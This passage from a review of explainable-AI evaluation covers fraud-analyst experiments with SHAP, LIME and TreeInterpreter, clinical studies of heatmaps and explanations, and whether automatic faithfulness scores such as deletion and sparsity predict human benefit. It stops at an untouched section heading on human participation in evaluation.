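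The formula assumes that the decisions are independent. But three analysts made all of them, each with personal habits, so they provide less information about analysts in general than 500 different people would. The researchers used regression models to adjust for differences between the three and obtained the same results. This makes it less likely that one unusual analyst produced the findings, but it can't show how a fourth would have behaved. Still, these three were the retailer's entire team, so the findings are directly relevant to that company.

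Regret is harder to measure than accuracy because a few large payments can dominate it. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, reanalysed the same decisions and calculated a 90% interval of 6.8% to 11.2% for the analysts' regret with the score alone, and 7.8% to 11.6% with SHAP. Treating the two arms as independent, the effect of adding SHAP lies somewhere between a reduction of 2.4 points and an increase of 3.4. The data are therefore compatible with SHAP cutting the retailer's losses by a quarter or raising them by a third. (Martin and colleagues' central estimate for the score alone was 9.2% instead of 8.9%. They suspect a small difference in how the two teams prepared the data.)

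The payments also differed between arms. Martin and colleagues calculated that the model's regret without analysts would have ranged from 10.2% on the TreeInterpreter arm's payments to 16.4% on the LIME arm's. LIME's regret of 11.6%, the worst in the experiment, may reflect an expensive set of payments more than the quality of its explanations.

The effect on catching fraud is even less certain, since an arm of 500 payments contained only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught 49% of frauds in the two arms without a list of features and an average of 37% in the five arms with one. A standard test on the pooled arms gives p ≈ 0.01, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although Amarasinghe and colleagues did not plan this comparison. The difference could mean that any list, even a meaningless one, distracts analysts from signs of fraud.

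But every arm with a list also came later in the experiment. The analysts approved 72% of payments in the first arm, 81% in the second, and more than 85% in the two placebo arms at the end. They may have become more lenient over time, in which case they would have caught less fraud in the later arms even without the lists. The order of the arms also affects the comparison between showing the score and showing only the details, because practice may account for some of the improvement when the analysts first saw the score.

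The researchers also chose the cost parameters after the experiment, which could have favoured a particular result, even unintentionally. Some of the values were rough. Customers had come back an average of 2.3 times within a year, which the researchers extended to a long-term value of λ = 3. They had no data on how often a customer tries again with another card, so they set β to one half. To test whether these choices mattered, they recalculated regret for many combinations of values, including fraud costs from one to six times the payment. No combination produced a significant difference between arms. This largely addresses the concern about picking favourable values, but the recalculations all used the same decisions, so they couldn't make up for the small sample.

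The experiment tested only one way of using explanations. The model was uncertain about nearly all of these payments, so the explanations may have been less informative than they would be for clear cases. The analysts received no feedback on their mistakes, whereas at work they learn from regular reviews. They told the researchers they would have liked to know how accurate earlier explanations had been and to see the important information in one window.

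### Which change made the difference?

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two experiments to seemingly small design choices. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, also cites the pair as a case where a slight change of setup led to contrasting conclusions. For the explanations, the contrast comes partly from how the first experiment was described. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that it found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. Neither experiment showed that explanations make analysts more accurate than the score alone does, although the estimated gains fell from between 5.5 and 8.7 points in the first experiment to between −1.3 and 1.0 in the second.

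The score lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment but raised it by 5.6 points in the second, and both changes were statistically significant at the 10% level. The money-based measure can't have caused this reversal, because the reversal appears in plain accuracy.

The first experiment's higher fraud rate could have affected accuracy simply by giving more weight to missed frauds. One can check this by calculating what the second experiment's accuracy would have been if half the payments had been fraudulent and the analysts' error rates had stayed the same. This adjusted accuracy is the average of the share of fraud caught and the share of legitimate payments not declined. With the score alone, for example, it is (49.3 + 88.0)/2 = 68.7%.

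| What the analysts saw | First experiment | Second experiment, adjusted to half fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 65.0% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 68.7% |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 65.4% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 64.2% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 63.9% |

The score still helps after the adjustment, so the different mix of payments does not explain the reversal by itself. The fraud rate could be responsible only if it changed how the analysts judged individual payments. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect little fraud would do worse when half the payments are fraudulent. That is plausible, but it would apply to every arm, so it doesn't explain why accuracy differs between the experiments by 18 points with the score alone and by only 3 to 8 points in the other arms.

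The option to escalate doesn't provide a simple explanation either. Even if every escalated payment had counted as a mistake, analysts in the second experiment would still have been much more accurate with the score (80.0%) than with the details only (70.7%). But the data can't rule out that having the option changed how the analysts dealt with doubtful payments.

Chance probably played some part. In the first experiment, the arm with the score alone had only 200 payments, and a 90% interval for its accuracy is about 45% to 57%. An unlucky run in that arm would have made the score look harmful and the explanations look helpful. On a small set of payments that all three analysts reviewed in that arm, their agreement was also no better than chance, although it had been moderate with the details only. But even the top of the interval is far below 68.7%, so something else probably contributed.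 Practice may have helped, since the analysts had already worked with the score and the explanations before the second experiment.

Because the researchers changed everything together, we can't tell from the two experiments which of these causes mattered. A study could separate them by changing one condition at a time, for instance by running sessions at both fraud rates with the same interface. It would also mix payments with and without explanations in each session, so practice affected both equally. At the true fraud rate, comparing one explanation method with the score alone would take about 4,800 payments to detect a gain from 82% to 85%. At 45 seconds each, reviewing them would take 60 hours, or 20 hours for each of the three analysts. The second experiment used 3,500 payments but divided them among seven arms.

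## What have medical tests of explanations found?

The fraud experiments involved three analysts at one company. Medical researchers have run many more tests of explanations, some with hundreds of clinicians, but few resemble daily work as closely. Some tests compare heatmaps with regions that radiologists have outlined, without anyone making a diagnosis. In others, clinicians make decisions about short written cases. A few use long recordings from operating theatres or sleep laboratories.

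Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues give some idea of how often clinicians take part. Of the 274 healthcare papers that reached their last round of screening, 84 had no user study, 39 did not evaluate the explanation, and 19 used a simulated AI instead of a trained model. The true share of papers without a user study is probably higher, because the search terms favoured papers that mentioned users or experiments. Of the 82 remaining studies, 50 looked at explanations as decision support. About half of the quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer.

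Tests of explanations in actual care seem to be the rarest. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviews 20 studies of AI for scans made at the patient's side. Fifteen didn't mention explanations, three used them only while developing the model, and two showed them to clinical staff. None of the 20 examined whether an explanation changed a decision.

### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

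In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested seven methods that produce heatmaps, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. They trained neural networks on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, to detect ten findings such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or an implanted device. Two radiologists outlined each finding on the test images to provide the ground truth. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to provide a human score to compare with the heatmaps' scores.

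One measure was intersection over union, the area that two regions share divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If a heatmap covers a lesion completely but is four times as large, the overlap score is only 0.25. The other measure, the hit rate, is how often the hottest point of the heatmap lies inside the outline. The two measures can give very different results. On one X-ray, the heatmap for fluid around the lungs had an overlap of 0.078 but still counted as a hit.

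Grad-CAM, which estimates how strongly each part of a coarse grid over the image influenced the output, generally did best. In the preprint's figures, its overlap with the ground truth was 26.6% lower than the human score on average, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The difference in overlap varied widely between findings. Grad-CAM scored 76.2% below the human score for lung lesions but 56.1% above it for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The radiologists did not agree closely with one another either. Their highest average overlap was 0.72, for enlarged hearts.

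Saporta and colleagues suspect that the gap comes partly from the heatmaps' coarseness. Grad-CAM produced a grid of 14 × 14 cells, which software stretched over images of about 2000 × 2000 pixels, so each cell covered a square about 143 pixels wide. Such a heatmap cannot trace a lesion smaller than a cell. This limits a radiologist who wants to see exactly where the lesion is, but it is weak evidence about whether the heatmap highlights the part of the image that the network used.

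The network detected implanted devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969. (The AUC is the chance that the network scores a random image with the finding higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Yet the average overlap was 0.163, and the hottest point lay on the device only 36% of the time. The network may have recognised devices from a small part of them, or from something else that tends to appear in the same X-rays, in which case a faithful heatmap would miss most of the outline. Or the network may have used the whole device and Grad-CAM put the heat in the wrong place.

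Saporta and colleagues compared heatmaps only on images where the network had correctly detected the finding, so misclassification can't explain the low scores. They still can't tell whether the low scores come from the network or the heatmaps, and they worry most that a hospital will reject a sound network because of a bad heatmap. A high score is ambiguous too. Like the edge filter in XAI-TRIS, a method that always highlighted the middle of the chest would ignore the network, yet it would overlap well with enlarged hearts because the heart is in much the same place on most chest X-rays. Overlap with an expert's outline therefore measures how plausible the heatmap is, or how good the network is, as much as how faithful the heatmap is to the network.

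*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* shows that a heatmap can look plausible and still score poorly. The researchers kept only the parts of a chest X-ray that a heatmap ranked highest and checked how well the network could still make its prediction. Grad-CAM's heatmaps looked more focused than those of Guided Integrated Gradients, which had the highest score (0.735), but Grad-CAM scored 0.594, worse than a random selection of pixels (0.683). The low score doesn't prove that Grad-CAM is unfaithful, because an X-ray with most of its content removed is an unusual input. The researchers also advise caution with the score, partly because a companion measure gave conflicting results.

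### Decisions on written cases

A heatmap that doesn't match a radiologist's judgment could still be useful if it helped the radiologist notice that the model was wrong. Regulators have hoped for this effect, and the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether the hope is justified with a randomised study, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (2023). The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* summarises the study. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read vignettes, which were short accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For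 each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

The first two vignettes did not include AI. In the next six, participants saw a model's ratings, and whether they also saw heatmaps was decided at random. Three of these six vignettes used a reasonably accurate model, and the other three used a deliberately biased one, such as a model that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. In a ninth vignette, the advice came from a hypothetical colleague, according to the medical news service MDedge.

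Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The ratings mattered much more than the heatmaps. With the accurate model, heatmaps added 1.5 points, but the two intervals overlap so much that the true contribution could easily be zero. With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered 2.3 points before rounding, but this recovery was not significant.

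The heatmaps did reveal the bias, and they appear to have been faithful to the model but of little use to clinicians. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted bones outside the lungs, because bone density falls with age. They showed which areas the model used, but not that it was inferring the patient's age from the bones. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant to pneumonia and then discount the model's rating. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

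The 95% interval for the effect of heatmaps on decisions with the biased model runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Explanations could therefore have repaired almost two-thirds of the damage from the biased model or made it about a quarter worse. The University of Michigan account is more definite than these data, opening with the claim that clinicians can't catch bad advice even when they have an explanation. The study is still much more informative than the fraud experiments about what explanations add, because it randomly assigned hundreds of people to see the same ratings with or without explanations.

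Smaller studies give mixed results. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Seeing the model's predictions made them more accurate, and adding explanations had only a small further effect overall. On images of mild disease, however, their improvement over unaided work was significant only with explanations. This suggests that explanations help with mild disease, but it doesn't directly test them against predictions alone. The explanations also made the doctors faster, whereas explanations slowed participants down in the fraud study.

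*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* collects 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse with explanations than with AI that gave none. This count gives a study of six doctors the same weight as one of 457, and a study that found no effect may have been too small to detect one. Still, the results show that explanations do not reliably help.

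Some of the variation may come from differences in participants' expertise. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, earlier research found that less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and that experts did not benefit significantly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin disease in which explanations made laypeople more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. People who know less can gain more from an explanation when the model is right, but they are also less likely to notice when it is wrong.

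A study of explanations needs to include wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* showed participants only correct advice from a mock-up algorithm, as the paper acknowledges. When all the advice is correct, anything that persuades people to agree with the AI will improve their accuracy, even an empty explanation.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did include a kind of placebo in its test of insulin dosing. In ten cases, the researchers made false explanations by shuffling the links between features and contributions, and did not tell the clinicians. Each clinician chose a dose without AI, then saw the AI's dose, and finally saw the false explanation. The researchers scored the effect with a measure that combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's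 confidence. This measure is questionable because an explanation can raise the score by making a clinician more confident in the same dose. In the fraud study, confidence rose without any significant improvement in decisions.

### Recordings of surgery and sleep

In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) used much fuller data than vignettes, which are brief by design. Their system, Prescience, predicts whether a patient's blood oxygen will fall too low. They trained and evaluated it on 53,126 procedures from two hospitals, with 3,905 features for each moment of an operation.

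Prescience shows the risk as a multiple of the normal odds and splits it into factors. In one example, a normal pulse lowers the odds, while a high body mass index and a low volume of air per breath raise them. Multiplying these by the remaining factors gives 0.75 × 1.2 × 1.4 × 1.9 ≈ 2.4 times the normal odds. An anaesthesiologist can't change the patient's weight during surgery but can change the volume of air, so the breakdown might help them choose a response as well as judge the risk.

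Five practising anaesthesiologists watched replays of recorded operations and estimated the risk before surgery in 198 cases and at 523 moments during surgery. They had Prescience's help for about half of the cases. The table gives the average AUC.

| Task | Anaesthesiologists alone | With Prescience's score and explanation | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at any time in the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
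| Risk in the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

No one saw the score without the explanation. This is a serious omission because, as the last column shows, an anaesthesiologist who copied the score and ignored the explanation would have reached 0.83 and 0.81, better than the group did with both. Lundberg and colleagues also observe that when the doctors moved away from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. If the explanations were meant to help the doctors recognise the model's mistakes, they did not help enough for the doctors to outperform the model.

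The cases were real but not typical. About half of the operations and a third of the moments led to low oxygen, and the University of Washington (2018) reports that the researchers deliberately chose moments that were hard to predict, such as a sudden drop after ten stable minutes. Lundberg and colleagues nevertheless estimated that Prescience could help doctors anticipate 2.4 million more episodes a year in the United States. They assumed that doctors currently foresee 15% of episodes and that the gains in the replays would carry over to ordinary surgery. The estimate covers the whole system and does not isolate the effect of the explanations.

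The sleep study, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, did compare AI help with and without explanations. Eight professionals each marked arousals, or brief disruptions of sleep, in about twelve hours of recordings. They worked by hand, with the AI's markings alone, and with markings plus explanations. They sometimes had the AI's help from the start and sometimes used it to review their own first pass. When they used it for review, their median score for finding individual arousals was about 30% higher with explanations than without. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

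This is the most favourable result from a realistic task among the studies here, but the explanations combined attributions from DeepLIFT with the AI's confidence and the threshold above which it marked an arousal. Confidence alone might have shown the participants which markings to check. Teams of humans and AI also outperformed unaided experts when the researchers scored them against the clinical standard used to train the AI. Anyone who accepts more of the AI's markings will tend to do well by that standard, and the explanations may simply have encouraged acceptance. The participants agreed more with one another when they had AI help, which is to be expected if they were all following the same model.

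The explanations also took time, and most participants preferred the faster arrangement, in which they had help from the start. A sleep laboratory would have to decide whether a better review is worth a longer wait for results.

The anaesthesia, retina and sleep studies each tested only a handful of specialists, which makes their results statistically weak. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 evaluations by clinicians and rated any with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, however good its design. The three studies would get the same rating. Across the 51 evaluations, feature attributions improved clinicians' opinions of a system more often than their decisions, and the evidence on decisions was unclear. Explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts looked more promising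 in several studies.

None of the experiments described here randomly assigned explanations during actual patient care. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* lists a prospective comparison of predictions with and without explanations as future work. Few systems may be available for such a trial. In 2018 the University of Washington said that Prescience was not quite ready for operating rooms, and in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) describe anesthesiology prediction models as still largely unadopted at the bedside.

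### What written cases leave out

Time pressure could change the results in either direction. A survey participant has time to notice that a heatmap highlights the bones. A doctor treating a patient in respiratory failure may look only at the rating, so the explanation can neither help nor mislead. Even an accurate explanation does harm if reading it delays treatment.

A vignette also contains only the facts its writer selected. Doctors in a hospital can discover that a rating is wrong in other ways, such as reading earlier notes, examining the patient again or ordering another test. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, which tested language models rather than explanations, similarly notes that psychiatric vignettes omit nonverbal cues and the patient's history over time. But a full record is much longer, so a short list of features might be more valuable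 there than beside a one-page summary.

Participants in Jabbour and colleagues' study saw a biased model only three times. Over months of use, a clinician might learn that a model overestimates the likelihood of pneumonia in older people, especially if its heatmaps keep highlighting bones and later tests keep showing something else. But a clinician who has seen hundreds of sensible heatmaps may stop looking at them before the first bad one appears. Half of the AI ratings in the vignettes came from biased models, which is hopefully a far higher share than a hospital would see.

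Finally, a wrong answer in a survey harms no patient, and the participant doesn't have to defend it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes how clinicians who assess infants for cerebral palsy reacted to a prototype that gave a risk without reasons. They wanted something they could compare with their own reading of the infant's movements, rather than the technical detail about the model that the developers had expected them to request. One clinician pointed out that she would be accountable for the final decision. Accountability might make a doctor check an explanation more carefully, but it might also make the doctor reluctant to overrule a model whose reasons are already in the patient's file.

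## Do automatic scores predict whether people are helped?

Developers usually compare explanation methods by computed scores rather than by experiments like those with fraud analysts and clinicians. A score would be a good substitute for an experiment if the methods that scored best also helped people most. Two studies from 2026 examined whether they do, one by comparing eight versions of the Shapley value and the other by using explanations whose correctness the researchers set.

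### How the scores work

A deletion score is meant to measure faithfulness. A program removes features from a case, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's output after each removal. If the explanation identifies the features the model relies on, the output should fall quickly. An insertion score restores features to an empty case instead, so the output should rise quickly. The overview *xAI-CV* (2025) describes the same idea applied to heatmaps, where researchers alter the most important pixels first.

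A fraud model can't process a payment that has no amount, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value with another one. The choice of replacement can decide which explanation scores best. For example, the invented fraud model from the first section starts at 300 points and adds 0.2 for every dollar and 100 for a new shipping address. Here it also adds 30 points for every payment the card has made that day. A $700 purchase to a new address, from a card with four payments that day, scores 300 + 140 + 100 + 120 = 660. Suppose that payments under review average $600, go to new addresses 60% of the time and come from cards with an average of three payments that day.

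The amount contributes 140 points, the payment count 120 and the address 100 when measured from zero. The order reverses when they are measured from the average, with the address contributing 40, the count 30 and the amount 20. Both sets are correct Shapley values for their reference points. The table shows the model's score as a program removes the features in each order.

| Features removed | Replaced by zero, amount first | Replaced by zero, address first | Replaced by average, amount first | Replaced by average, address first |
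|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 660 | 660 | 660 | 660 |
| One | 520 | 560 | 640 | 620 |
| Two | 400 | 440 | 610 | 590 |
| Three | 300 | 300 | 570 | 570 |
| Mean after removals | 407 | 433 | 607 | 593 |

When the test replaces features with zeros, the explanation measured from zero has the better (lower) mean, 407 against 433. When the test uses averages instead, the other explanation does better, with 593 against 607. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) repeat an existing criticism of such scores, that the test favours any method that uses the same replacement value internally.

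Sensitivity measures how stable an explanation is when the case changes slightly. It is the change in the explanation divided by the change in the model's output, and lower values are better. In the fraud model, adding $10 to a payment raises both the output and the amount's contribution by 2 points, so the sensitivity is 1. An explanation that gave the same numbers for every payment would get a perfect score of 0, even though the analyst would learn nothing about the payment from it.

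Sparsity measures how far an explanation concentrates on a few features. One version is the ratio

$$\frac{\sum_i|\phi_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i\phi_i^2}},$$

where $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$. If one of three features has all 90 points, the ratio is 90/90 = 1. If each has 30, it is 90/52 ≈ 1.73, so a lower ratio means a sparser explanation. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a paper on AI in vehicles, uses a different formula, the Gini index, and takes it as given that sparser explanations are easier for people to understand. Sparsity has no direct connection with faithfulness, since an explanation can be short and wrong.

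### Eight versions of the Shapley value

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether such scores predict how people respond to explanations. They used the same eight definitions of the Shapley value as in their comparison of fast and slow estimates, and trained two models on each of five datasets: Adult, German Credit, HELOC, a public set of maternal health measurements, and card payments from a real fraud detection system.

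The 37 participants included five professional fraud analysts. Many of the others knew machine learning and Shapley values well, but on four of the five datasets fewer than one in seven said they knew the subject. Participants saw each case's details and the model's score. Except in the control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest contributions, with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They judged whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing. Each participant saw a random mix of conditions without knowing which definition was in use, so practice could not favour one definition, as it may have done in the earlier fraud experiments.

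The results from 3,735 case reviews are odds ratios. The odds of a correct decision are the number of right decisions divided by the number of wrong ones, and a ratio above 1 means that the explanation improved those odds. The 95% intervals in the table are calculated from the standard errors that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues report. Accuracy and confidence are compared with seeing no explanation, and clarity with the average explanation. A lower deletion score is better.

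| What replaces an unknown feature | Deletion score | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 1.04 (0.71 to 1.52) | 1.20 (0.94 to 1.53) | 0.57 (0.46 to 0.70) |
| The feature's average | 0.19 | 1.05 (0.71 to 1.55) | 1.49 (1.16 to 1.91) | 1.17 (0.93 to 1.48) |
| Random values from a fixed range | 0.15 | 0.84 (0.58 to 1.22) | 1.02 (0.79 to 1.31) | 0.79 (0.63 to 0.99) |
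| Values from the whole dataset (marginal) | 0.16 | 0.76 (0.53 to 1.09) | 1.11 (0.87 to 1.42) | 1.18 (0.94 to 1.49) |
| The same, drawn separately for each feature | 0.16 | 1.19 (0.81 to 1.74) | 1.20 (0.92 to 1.56) | 1.52 (1.19 to 1.94) |
| Values that fit the known features (conditional) | 0.16 | 0.99 (0.68 to 1.44) | 1.58 (1.23 to 2.02) | 1.23 (0.98 to 1.54) |
| Values from altered cases with a different output | 0.20 | 1.02 (0.69 to 1.50) | 1.55 (1.20 to 2.00) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.61) |
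| Values from cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.18 | 0.79 (0.54 to 1.15) | 1.30 (1.02 to 1.65) | 0.68 (0.54 to 0.86) |

No definition reliably improved people's accuracy, while several raised their confidence. But the intervals for accuracy are wide. If people are right 70% of the time without an explanation, an odds ratio between 0.81 and 1.74 corresponds to an accuracy between 65% and 80% with one, so the study can't rule out a gain large enough to matter to a bank. The model's errors had a much larger effect, with an odds ratio of 0.19 and a standard error of 0.02. People were far more likely to be wrong when the model was wrong, which suggests that they relied heavily on its score.

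The paper does not report separate results for the proprietary fraud data. Its abstract mentions the 3,735 reviews alongside "a realistic fraud-detection environment", but the reviews also cover four public datasets, and the researchers analyzed them all in a single statistical model. The pooled results can't show whether explanations work differently on deployment data, although the researchers have published the reviews and someone else could separate them. Overall, the five professional analysts did not differ significantly from the other participants in accuracy, confidence or clarity ratings. The analysts found the last definition in the table confusing, but the paper doesn't break down their accuracy or confidence by definition.

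The zero-baseline definition had the best deletion score, but people found it the least clear. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues then tested whether the scores were associated with clarity or confidence in individual cases, adjusting for case difficulty and participant expertise. No score was positively associated with either, and sparsity was negatively associated with confidence. They show the sparsity result only in a chart, without a number. Their sparsity ratio falls as an explanation becomes sparser, and they don't say whether they reversed it for this analysis, so the direction of the effect needs confirming. If people were less confident with sparser explanations, the display may be part of the reason. It showed only four features, so a very sparse explanation would appear as one long bar and three very short ones, and people may feel less sure when they see fewer reasons.

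A more serious limitation is that this analysis compared the scores with clarity and confidence rather than with accuracy. People who become more confident without making better decisions haven't been helped, so a score can fail to predict confidence and still predict whether people are helped. The eight definitions also had no measurable effect on accuracy, so there was little difference in accuracy for any score to predict. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that they "proved" a decoupling between scores and human use. They have good evidence that a better score doesn't make an explanation seem clearer, but much less evidence about whether it leads to better decisions.

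### Setting the correctness of an explanation

To test whether faithfulness matters to people, researchers have to vary it and keep everything else the same. Comparing existing methods doesn't do this, because a LIME heatmap and a Grad-CAM heatmap also differ in sharpness and in how much they highlight. Researchers can't produce an explanation that is exactly 85% correct without knowing the fully correct one, and nobody knows that for a model trained on deployment data. The strongest argument for keeping synthetic data is that they let researchers test the assumption behind every faithfulness score, that faithfulness matters to people.

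*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, run online with 200 people who had at least a bachelor's degree. Participants saw a wavy line of 200 points and predicted whether an AI would assign it to class A or class B. The researchers had added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) of 30 points at a random place. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to find without help. A heatmap showed where it was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley.

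Each participant belonged to one of four groups. In the first, the heatmap fully covered the added part. In the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area was correct. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Named the right pattern |
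|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. At 85%, accuracy was 6.6 points lower than at 100%, but this result was inconclusive because the 95% interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy did not detectably fall between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a fall of 10 points or more.

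Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold, somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make no difference. A simpler account fits equally well. Accuracy may have fallen steadily and then stopped falling because people were already close to guessing. A straight line from 69.0% to 54.4% gives 61.7% at the halfway point, close to the 62.5% that the 85% group reached. A further loss of 10 points from 54.4% would have put the last group well below 50%, which is very unlikely if people were guessing.

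Scores varied widely among the 51 participants who saw fully correct heatmaps. Of these, 23 predicted at least 80% of the lines correctly, while many others remained near 50%. Only 12 of the 23 could name the pattern the AI used. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 75% of the lines correctly. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. Of those with the least correct heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with fully correct ones.

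Controlling the explanations made the experiment less realistic. The AI's answers followed the rule without error and didn't come from a trained model, so a heatmap that was right about the AI was also right about the task. Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the worst heatmaps misled people or just failed to help them. Real methods also make mistakes other than shifting the highlighted area sideways.

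### Earlier studies with images

Before 2026, researchers mostly looked for a link between automatic scores and helpfulness by comparing existing heatmap methods. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople to decide whether an image classifier's labels were right. Correlations between the heatmaps' scores and people's accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. The scores measured overlap with a box that a person had drawn around the object, so the study tested plausibility, not deletion. People were about as accurate with heatmaps from a program that ignored the classifier and found the most prominent object as they were with Grad-CAM's (72.1% against 72.6% on everyday images).

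Colin and colleagues tested whether deletion scores predict how useful heatmaps are to people. Participants studied images with the model's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted its outputs for new images without heatmaps. In a version of the wolf and husky task, Grad-CAM raised their accuracy to 1.34 times that of people who had seen no heatmaps. In a task with two families of leaves, the best methods raised it to 1.13 times. In a task with two species of fox, no method helped. Methods with better deletion scores were not more useful, and may have been slightly less so, although each task compared only six methods. The plain gradient was among the least useful methods in the wolf task but among the most useful in the leaf task.

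*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared LIME, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, another gradient-based method, with 166 participants. According to Baer and colleagues' summary, which method came out best depended on whether the methods were judged by people's ratings, their performance or the computed scores.

### Poor scores or a different purpose?

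The weak links may mean that the scores don't measure faithfulness well. The fraud example shows how much a deletion score can depend on an arbitrary replacement value. In the Shapley study, the last definition in the table had the best insertion score, 0.95, but the third-worst deletion score. Two good measures of the same quality should agree more closely. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) warn that researchers often build such scores on intuition, and propose checking the scores' reliability with ideas from psychological testing.

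Unreliable measurements weaken any correlation. According to a standard formula from psychological testing,

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 to 1. If both are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.3. The human side can be as noisy as the scores. Nguyen and colleagues had only about two people judge each image with each type of explanation, so their low correlations might understate a real link.

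Another defence of the scores is that they measure faithfulness and were never meant to predict usefulness. For example, the heatmap of the snow behind the wolves would deserve a good deletion score even though it doesn't help people name the animal. Colin and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the result with the foxes. A heatmap can correctly show that the model used the ears without showing what about the ears mattered, and the two species' ears look much alike. According to *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, by Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, researchers don't agree on what heatmaps are for. A single score can't predict how well a heatmap serves several different purposes.

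The correctness experiment gives a rough idea of how well a perfect faithfulness score would predict participants' accuracy, because the researchers knew how correct every heatmap was. The group averages and standard deviations imply that correctness accounted for about 13% of the variation in accuracy between participants, a correlation of about 0.36. Some of the remaining variation was luck, since each person answered only 20 test questions. Still, the correlation was modest for a task designed so that people could rely only on the explanation. It would probably be lower where people can also use their own knowledge, as fraud analysts and doctors do.

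Better scores would therefore solve only part of the problem. Sparsity can't be defended on the grounds that scores have a different purpose, because the case for short explanations is that people find them easier. The evidence for this is mixed. Simpler heatmaps were more useful in Colin and colleagues' wolf task, but the results for leaves were inconclusive. The results of the Shapley study point the other way, at least for confidence.

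Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend using faithfulness scores to debug explanations, which is reasonable because a method that does very badly on a sound test of correctness is unlikely to help people understand a model. But a small lead on a deletion score is a poor reason to choose one method over another, since even a known drop in correctness from 100% to 85% had no conclusive effect on 102 people.

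## How should people take part in the evaluation, and can anything replace them?

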